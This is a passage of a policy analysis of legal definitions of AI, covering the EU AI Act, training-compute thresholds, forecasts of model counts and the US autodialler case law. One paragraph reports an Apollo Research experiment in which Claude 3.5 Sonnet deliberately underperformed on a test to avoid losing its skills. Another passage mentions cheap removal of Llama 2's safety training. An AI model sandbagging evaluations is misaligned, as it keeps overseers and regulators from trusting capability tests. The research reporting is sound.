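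The guidelines are also inconsistent about chess. A traditional chess engine uses minimax, a search method that looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always make the best reply, and judges the resulting positions with a formula. The guidelines exclude this method because it doesn't need to learn from data, yet they include "search and optimisation methods" in their list of AI techniques. The inconsistency doesn't need to be resolved for chess, which isn't a high-risk use, but a program might use similar search methods to dispatch ambulances, which is.

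A language model is easy to classify as AI. It learns from data by predicting the next token, which the guidelines give as an example of machine learning, and it produces content. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, and some of those rules depend on the amount of training compute.

### Can any definition of AI pass the test?

Schuett's case against using the term "AI" to set a law's scope rests on six requirements for legal definitions. Besides the two about breadth, a definition should be:

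- **Precise:** it should be possible to say clearly whether a case falls under it.
- **Understandable:** people without expert knowledge should in principle be able to apply it.
- **Practicable:** checking a case should take little effort and only information that people typically have.
- **Flexible:** it should accommodate technical progress.

He derived most of these from principles that bind legislators, such as the EU's principle of legal certainty and the American doctrine that a law is void if people must guess at its meaning. He then tested existing definitions, including the EU's 2021 proposal, and found that they met only the requirement of flexibility. They were too vague and covered harmless systems such as game-playing programs. Some were also too narrow. For example, a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals leaves out a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise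 pedestrians.

Schuett's alternative, defining whatever causes each risk, avoids arguments about whether a credit formula is intelligent. But it requires legislators to know the risks in advance and to write a new definition for each one.

The final EU text still seems to fail on precision, given the dispute over logistic regression. It may also fail on practicability, because the guidelines warn against applying the definition "mechanically" and say that no exhaustive list of what it covers is possible.

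In *How VADER is your AI?*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) want to repair the legal definition of AI instead of dropping it. Their framework, VADER ("validated as appropriately-defined for regulation"), scores a definition against seven requirements, using examples of AI, other computing, and work from other fields. Three requirements come from successful data privacy laws. A definition should avoid referring to technologies that may become obsolete, treat all parts of the market alike, and use unambiguous technical terms. The other four concern scope. A definition should be objective, include every AI technique, exclude ordinary computing, and exclude work from fields such as engineering and statistics.

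A definition that affects the market unevenly, or fails to exclude ordinary computing or other fields, gets the worst rating, "critical risk". A definition that fails any other requirement is rated "revision needed". None of the seven definitions examined passed. The OECD's 2019 definition was broad enough to cover thermostats and steam-engine speed governors, yet it missed generative AI. The 2023 update added generative AI but still covered thermostats. A Brazilian bill did better because it covered only computational systems that used certain AI techniques, but it left out generative AI and some search methods.

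The paper rates the EU's 2021 proposal a critical risk in its text but "revision needed" in its table. The first rating fits the scoring rules better, because the proposal covered ordinary statistics and optimisation. The final Article 3(1) uses nearly the same words as the 2023 OECD definition, which scored "critical risk", though recital 12 would probably exclude a simple thermostat.

VADER measures how well a definition matches what computer scientists call AI, not how well it serves a law's purpose. Bezerra and colleagues recommend listing only techniques that are exclusive to AI. Logistic regression comes from statistics, so a definition with a perfect score would probably exempt the credit formula. Their recommendation would also bring back an annex of techniques, which legislators would have to keep up to date.

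### The case for a broad definition

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson disagrees with critics of broad definitions. Haataja and Bryson (2023), in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, argue that heavy duties on AI encourage companies to pretend that their systems are not intelligent. They therefore want "the simplest, broadest definition possible" combined with modest duties. They think a system that makes life-changing decisions should meet the same standard of care whether it uses a language model, Excel macros or "steam-punk clockwork".

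In *From Definition to Regulation*, Bryson (2025) gives the example of someone who is refused a loan and needs enough of an explanation to check that the lender respected their rights. They need this explanation whatever technique the lender used. A company with a simple system should find it easy to show that it took proper care, so a broad definition adds little burden. Under a narrow definition, companies can escape the rules by avoiding the label "AI", and unsafe software can end up making important decisions.

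Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm simple software can do. From 2015 to 2019, it calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including when they had correctly reported no income and claimed benefits. The government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The software did arithmetic under a human-written rule, so it would almost certainly fall outside the EU's definition.

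Companies that switch techniques to avoid the law won't always choose worse ones. A lender that replaces an opaque model with a short formula may make its decisions easier to explain. A narrow definition does harm when the replacement is less accurate or just as opaque and the law doesn't require anyone to check it.

Bryson's argument also requires the duties to be light, and people disagree about whether they are. She recalls that an American think tank estimated that complying with the first draft would cost each company about two million euros a year. Haataja, who has run software companies, put it at 80,000 to 200,000 euros. Even the lower figure is substantial for a small firm. Bryson and Haataja objected when the Parliament added duties, such as an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, because these gave companies a stronger reason to avoid the label.

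### When a broad definition does harm

The AI Act's main rules apply only to programs that both meet its definition of AI and have a listed use. Suppose that 900 of a company's 1,000 programs count as AI and 30 of those have high-risk uses. If legislators narrowed the definition to cover only 300 programs, they would free at most 30 from the high-risk duties, and those are the programs that concerned them most. The rest of the 600 excluded programs never had those duties. The European Commission makes the same point in its guidelines, writing that the "vast majority" of systems will face no requirements under the Act even if they count as AI.

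One duty, however, applies to every system that counts as AI. Since February 2025, companies that provide or use such a system have had to take steps to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. The guidelines classify a machine learning spam filter as AI, so this duty covers almost every office.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package that Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes as the basis for negotiations between the EU's institutions. The proposal left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged but would replace the companies' training duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. The definition's breadth would then matter less.

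A broad definition does far more damage in a ban on "AI" than in a law that restricts only listed uses. If a city used the EU's definition to ban AI from its offices, it would ban its own spam filters, much as San Francisco's ban on facial recognition covered the city's own iPhones.

In a moratorium on regulating AI, a broad definition removes legal protections instead of adding restrictions. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The bill took its definition of AI from a 2020 federal law that uses almost the same words as the OECD's 2019 definition, which covered thermostats. It defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produced a score,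 classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision.

A credit score from logistic regression clearly fits that description. The moratorium could therefore have suspended state rules on how insurers use credit scores, some of which are much older than recent AI laws. It might also have suspended San Francisco's face recognition ban. The moratorium's supporters wanted to spare AI developers from following 50 different sets of rules, which is a reason to suspend state chatbot laws but hardly insurance rules.

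The bill exempted criminal laws and general laws that treated systems within its definitions the same as comparable systems outside them. The second exception might have saved a ban on lending discrimination that applied to every method of assessing borrowers. But a rule written only for credit scores would have had trouble qualifying, because the bill defined automated decision systems so broadly that few comparable systems fell outside the definition. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025.

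## Do training-compute thresholds pick out the right models?

Legislators who worry only about the most powerful AI models can regulate every model whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. They then don't have to decide whether a credit formula counts as AI. Like the speed limits on exported computers, the number of operations is a proxy. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is.

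| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it requires above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, as an indicator | Documentation, copyright policy | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵, as a presumption | Risk assessment, security, incident reports | Applies since August 2025 |
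| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with other conditions | Risk assessment and mitigation | In force since January 2026 |
| US export control on model weights | 10²⁶ | Export licence | Abandoned May 2025 |
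| Treaty proposals | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ | No training at all | Proposals only |

California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

The export control, part of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, covered a model's weights, or parameters, which are all anyone needs to run a copy. It exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so it would have loosened as published models improved. American companies would not have needed a licence to export a model no better than one available for free, but one company's decision to publish could also have released its competitors' models from control.

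The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The 10²³ figure comes instead from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain that nobody could list all those tasks, so the Commission chose a number that developers can check. The Commission expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

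A model can be classified correctly even when the compute threshold alone would misclassify it. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech. It is over the threshold and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because it does one narrow task. A model below the threshold is covered if it turns out to be general-purpose.

The draft guidelines had proposed a threshold of 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it tenfold because its examples of models below 10²³ came from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

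The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold. A developer whose model passes it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, according to its *General FAQ*.

### How to estimate training compute

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

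For each token, the model makes its prediction using one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and trained on almost as much text, 14.8 trillion tokens. But it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the model, in this case 37 billion parameters. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the model over the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

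| Limit (FLOP) | Where it appears | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU, general-purpose models | Over | Over |
| 10²⁴ | Strictest proposed treaty ban | Over | Over |
| 10²⁵ | EU, systemic risk | Over | Under |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York, South Korea | Under | Under |
| 10²⁷ | Loosest proposed treaty bans | Under | Under |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks. Yet the EU's presumption covers Llama but not V3, because DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the compute.

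The formula also shows that 10²³ is high for a small model. The Commission describes it as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a lot of data, but such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach it, more than Llama 3.1 405B used. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 7.5 × 10²², which is above the draft threshold but below the final one.

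Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The EU accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ could have used slightly more than 10²⁵. The overview also lists what to leave out of the estimate, including failed experiments and the compute for testing the finished model.

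The EU counts only operations on floating-point numbers, while the American laws also count operations on integers. In principle, a developer could therefore avoid the EU thresholds by training with integers, though no large developer is known to do so. The limits on AI chips adjust for how many bits each number has, but none of these laws does. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, but each 8-bit operation still counted as one operation.

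### Better algorithms and borrowed ability

The number of capable models that fall below a fixed threshold grows every year because developers learn to get the same results with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The compute needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would therefore fall to 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years at the low end of that range, and in less than seven months at the high end.

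Distillation is one way to save compute. A developer has a large model write answers and then trains a smaller model to imitate them, which takes far less compute than learning the same skills from raw text. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on answers from its much larger R1 model, and the small model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

The EU guidelines count the compute that a larger model uses to generate training data, even data that the developer later discards. This usually adds little to the total. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2 per cent of the compute used to train it. The guidelines don't count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is already public. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with distillation more directly,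 by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

The formula covers only pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward for good answers. Both the EU and California count this stage, but it can change a model's abilities much more than it changes the compute total. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason at length before answering. This took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for V3, and raised the score on a hard mathematics competition from 39 to 80 per cent.

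Developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning. An outsider who knows only a model's parameter count and how much text it was trained on will therefore increasingly underestimate its total training compute.

None of the laws counts the compute a model uses when it runs, even though a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. V3 could write a thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each with 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming about two operations per active parameter for each token. That is less than a millionth of its training compute.

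Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability which requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not experimental results. Run-time compute has to be paid for at every use, and Barnett notes that reaching dangerous levels of ability this way might take a large cluster of chips, which governments can monitor more easily than a laptop. Even so, a regulator who tests only a model's short answers may underestimate what a wealthy user can get from it.

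### Biology models

The 2023 US order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because even one that isn't very large might help someone design a dangerous virus. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, released Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula, its training took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 22 times the order's threshold for biology.

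No law in force in 2026 seems to cover the biology model Evo 2 through a compute threshold. Its training compute is far below 10²⁶ FLOP, and it doesn't meet the EU's indicator for general-purpose models because it generates DNA sequences instead of language. The research group Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none.

Whether this is underreach depends on what biology models can do. In September 2025, researchers reported using Evo models to design working viruses that infect only bacteria and could help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. The lower threshold of 10²³ would overreach, because it would cover many models for designing medicines and enzymes along with any dangerous ones.

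### More models every year

As developers spend more on training, ordinary models begin to exceed a compute threshold, even though better algorithms let capable models stay below it. When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023, developers had announced four of the models that Epoch AI now lists above it. By mid-2025, the list had 33.

Two forecasts from 2025 extended the trend. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would keep growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, or about tenfold every 18 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) instead projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes as developers had in the past.

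| Forecast | For | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

Epoch AI's ranges come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario for investment, and Kumar and Manning's are 90 per cent confidence intervals. Both forecasts leave out most small variants of a model. For example, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is built on V3.

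By mid-2025 Epoch AI had published figures above 10²⁶ for two models, xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Leading developers mostly don't say how much compute they use, so it is hard to tell how close the total now is to 30. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates above 10²⁵ as high-precision, and it names another 22 models that might exceed that level.

Even experts' ideas of what counts as a large training run go out of date quickly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2025, described 10²⁶ operations as above the frontier. Grok-3 had come out the month before, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 4.6 × 10²⁶.

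The Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology requires it, but Ansari still listed the same figure in September 2026. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore still presumed to be one of the most advanced models more than two years after its release. Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance because it was on the market before the rules applied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier paper by Ansari (2026), reports that Erben and colleagues proposed raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly.

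Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would exempt Llama and many other older models. But if V3 was a miss at 10²⁵, the higher threshold would also miss efficient models trained with up to ten times as much compute. No single threshold can account for both bigger training budgets, which are a reason to raise it, and better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expect this threshold to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan for. It works well for a law about the newest and least understood models but badly for a law about a particular danger, because a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 can still do so after larger models appear. The suggested export limit based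 on the world's 500 fastest computers had the same weakness.

### How the EU counts modified models

Companies often adapt each other's models, so a law that uses a compute threshold also needs a rule about who is responsible for the adapted model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold (10²³ or 10²⁵ operations).

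A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than most companies have used to train any model. If another company had turned V3 into R1, the 5 per cent of V3's training compute this took would have been far too little to make that company a provider, despite the jump in ability. If three companies in turn each added 30 per cent, the last would offer a model with roughly twice the original training compute, but none of them would have exceeded the one-third threshold.

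The rule spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for the largest developers. A firm that does exceed the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the model carries systemic risk. But a small modification can do a lot of damage. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model with less than $200 of computing.

California's definition counts the computing power used in the original training run plus any used in later fine-tuning. On a literal reading, a start-up that slightly fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations arguably has a frontier model of its own. The revenue test would still exempt the start-up from most of the law's duties.

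### The case for compute as a first filter

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. In his veto message, he warned that a law about only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" and that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

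The computer scientist Sara Hooker had argued on more technical grounds that summer, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker's examples include Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the older Falcon 180B although it took about a fifth of the compute to train. Hooker preferred thresholds that adjust as models change, combined with other measures of risk.

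Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. They defend it as an initial filter for choosing which models regulators should examine, not as a test of which models are dangerous. Compute correlates with ability, and outsiders can in principle check the figure. Developers can also calculate it before a model exists, whereas they can't test for dangerous skills until there is a model to test. On this view, the later evaluation should decide what a developer has to do.

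DeepSeek's models are the best evidence for Hooker's argument. V3 performed well with little compute, and a little more training soon produced the much stronger R1, with total training compute still below 10²⁵ operations. Evo 2 fits Newsom's warning about specialised models, though nobody has shown that it is as dangerous as the largest general ones.

Epoch AI's compute estimates give Heim and Koessler some support. When a developer publishes no figures, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When checked against models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates that close would be impossible if compute and ability were unrelated, at least among models of similar efficiency. But an error of that size is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch AI's method would have placed Alibaba's Qwen-2.5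 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above a threshold of 10²⁵, when its true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

The events of 2026 also support using a compute threshold as a filter. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders which says that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, have acquired dangerous abilities to carry out cyberattacks. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Epoch AI puts both companies' 2024 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so their 2026 models almost certainly exceed it too. A threshold would have pointed regulators to the right companies, along with some harmless older models.

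Missing a dangerous model matters less if the law has another way to cover it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, so it could still have covered a model like V3. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, keeps the same 10²⁶ threshold and gives regulators no such power. A state agency will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information and report incidents, so it does less harm than SB 1047 would have done to a company whose model turns out to be safe, but a small dangerous model escapes it just as easily.

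Both sides assume that developers report their compute honestly. Ansari found in April 2026 that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to verify the figures. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The open letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute.

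### Thresholds that would ban training

The argument for using a compute threshold as a filter doesn't extend to a ban, because regulators can't evaluate a model that nobody may train. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposals for international agreements that would prohibit large training runs. The proposed limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban it above 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues would ban it above 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵, as would Aguirre.

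A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which millions of people have used without catastrophe. Supporters accept that overreach because they think failing to stop a dangerous model could do irreversible harm. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, argues that governments could never verify that every copy of such a model had been deleted. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. A very low threshold is reasonable if missing one model could kill millions of people, but people who doubt that danger will consider almost all of its restrictions needless.

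A limit on training compute would have to be lowered as algorithms improve, so Barnett's plan also restricts research that makes training more efficient. Bernstein's encryption case suggests that American courts might object to extending the prohibition from computers to ideas.

A low limit is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, unless someone is hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. A hundred, which fit in a shipping container, would take less than ten months. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, and many university departments own more than that.

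## Can a law define a system by what it is capable of?

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so legislators might prefer to define systems by their abilities. Congress tried this with telephone equipment in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler, and defines that equipment by what it has the "capacity" to do. Regulators extended the definition to ordinary smartphones, and the Supreme Court later narrowed it so much that it excluded many of the systems companies use for automated calls and texts.

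### How a smartphone became an autodialler

According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Declines To Extend Telephone Consumer Protection Act's Coverage*, the definition covers equipment that has the capacity both to store or produce numbers to call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. A random generator makes up phone numbers, and a sequential one counts through them in order. Congress worried that random dialling would reach emergency lines, and that sequential dialling would tie up every line in an office at once.

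Anyone who uses an autodialler to call or text a mobile phone without consent can owe the recipient $500 per call or text, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. If a system's capacity alone is enough to make it an autodialler, the recipient doesn't have to prove how the caller chose the number.

In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, decided that "capacity" included functions that new software could add later. It excluded only far-fetched modifications, such as turning a rotary phone into an autodialler. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down this interpretation, pointing out that it covered every smartphone, since anyone can add automatic dialling by downloading an app. Under the FCC's interpretation, someone who texted a party invitation to ten people without their advance consent could owe them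 $5,000 in total.

Six months later, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, widened the definition in a different way. In *Marks v. Crunch San Diego*, a gym had sent advertising texts to a stored list of numbers. The court held that equipment without a number generator could still be an autodialler if it could store numbers and dial them automatically. That definition arguably covers smartphones, which store contacts and can send automatic replies.

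The Ninth Circuit then applied the same test to Facebook, which texts its users when someone logs in to their account from a new device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?*, Noah Duguid had no Facebook account but kept getting these alerts even after he asked the company to stop. The court let his suit proceed. Its decision was part of a wider split among the appeals courts, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA's Definition of Autodialer* (2021).

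The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). It held that an autodialler must be able to use a random or sequential generator to either store or produce numbers. The Court warned that Duguid's reading would have covered "virtually all modern cell phones". Facebook's system fell outside the definition because it sent texts to particular numbers already in its database (Romoser, 2021, *Court says Facebook did not violate anti-spam law*).

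| Equipment | FCC, 2015 | *Marks*, 2018 | *Duguid*, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that dials random numbers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| System that texts a stored customer list | Covered if software could add a number generator | Covered | Not covered |
| Ordinary smartphone | Covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |

The narrower reading fits the worry about emergency lines but does little for people who want fewer automated texts, because companies now mostly contact numbers on lists. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, writes that the technology still covered is obsolescent. Duguid had warned of this, and the U.S. Supreme Court replied that it could not rewrite the statute to update it. Some unwanted calls are still illegal because the Act separately restricts artificial and prerecorded voices.

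The word "capacity" made the definition too broad because cheap software can give a general-purpose device almost any function. The definition was also too narrow, because its phrase about number generators referred to a technique that callers had largely abandoned.

### Capacity now or capacity later

The justices decided which function counts, but not whether equipment must already have it or only be able to acquire it. In 2022 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, avoided that question in *Panzarella v. Navient Solutions*. It focused on the law's operative verb and held that a caller breaks the law only by using the number generator to make the call. That protects smartphone owners whatever apps exist, but the recipient once again has to find out how the caller chose the number.

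A law about AI models that are "capable of" breaking into computers would raise the same question, because the phrase could refer to the model as its developer released it or to the model after someone has given it tools and further training. A law that counts only the released version misses a model that any user can easily upgrade. Counting every possible upgrade would leave the law with no obvious limit, since enough extra training can teach a general model almost anything. The law would then cover harmless open models, just as the FCC's reading covered smartphones.

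A law could count only the abilities that someone could bring out of a system for less than a stated sum. That sum might have to be low, given how cheaply researchers removed Llama 2's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) concludes from such experiments that tests of an original model reveal little about the versions other people make from it.

Removing safety training stops a model from refusing requests, but it doesn't teach the model chemistry. A developer who tests a version that never refuses can therefore learn a good deal about what a copy would do if someone cheaply removed its safety training. The test tells the developer much less about a copy that someone has trained on new data or connected to better tools.

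### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model that passes a fair test has the ability. A model that fails may lack it, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Suppose a law restricts any model that can solve at least half of 100 hacking tasks, and testers get these invented results:

| How they test the same model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each task, with a plain question | 22 |
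| One attempt, with tools for writing and running code | 41 |
| Ten attempts with the same tools, keeping the best | 58 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on similar tasks | 67 |

The law applies to this model under the last two methods but not the first two. Unless the law specifies a method, a developer will prefer to test with a plain question.

A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed if the user can try many times. If it succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user can recognise the one that worked. A hacker can easily check whether an attempt got into a computer, but checking is much harder for someone trying to make a biological virus.

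A model may also do worse on a test on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave models an arithmetic test along with documents saying that a score above 50 per cent would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34 per cent, against 99 per cent when the documents gave it a reason to do well. The experiment was artificial, but a legal threshold on capability also attaches restrictions to a high score.

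Developers have a similar incentive. They want high scores to advertise, but under a capability law they would want low scores on the tests that decide whether the law applies.

Outside auditors can't yet fully correct for this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels were not technically feasible in January 2026. Most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Companies that allowed deeper access could strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether the results were published.

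Test results also go out of date because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A legal classification based on such a test would need to lapse too, but a developer can hardly plan a business around a legal status that changes every month.

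### Who runs the test, and when

A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance but can only forecast its abilities from smaller models. Particular skills are hard to predict, so the developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before learning that a law applies to the model.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on which act the law restricts. If a law requires stronger security before a company releases a dangerous model, the company can test the finished model to find out whether the requirement applies. Under a ban on creating such a model, that test would come too late, although testing partly trained versions would give some warning.

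Toh and Jain describe three arrangements for classifying models. Developers can classify their own models, which is fast but lacks independent checks. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carry authority but are slow and crude. The third, which Toh and Jain prefer, is for an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify the results. The body would place each system in one of three tiers, with the public free to use the lowest and only vetted organisations allowed to use the highest.

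The tier would depend on a system's capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. A system would go into the highest tier that any of these four measures indicated. This rule catches systems that look dangerous on only one measure, but it also produces more false alarms. If each measure wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless systems, independently of the others, the four together would flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

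### The EU's power to designate models

The EU's AI Act combines a capability definition with other criteria. A general-purpose model presents systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. In doing so it has to consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

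- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or estimates based on the cost, time or energy of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do, how easily it learns new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
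- the number of registered end users

Only the benchmarks and evaluations measure ability directly. The first three criteria describe what went into the model, and the last two describe how many people use it. The Commission could therefore designate a widely used model partly for its popularity. Popularity has some relevance if the danger is a fault that spreads through thousands of businesses, but it doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

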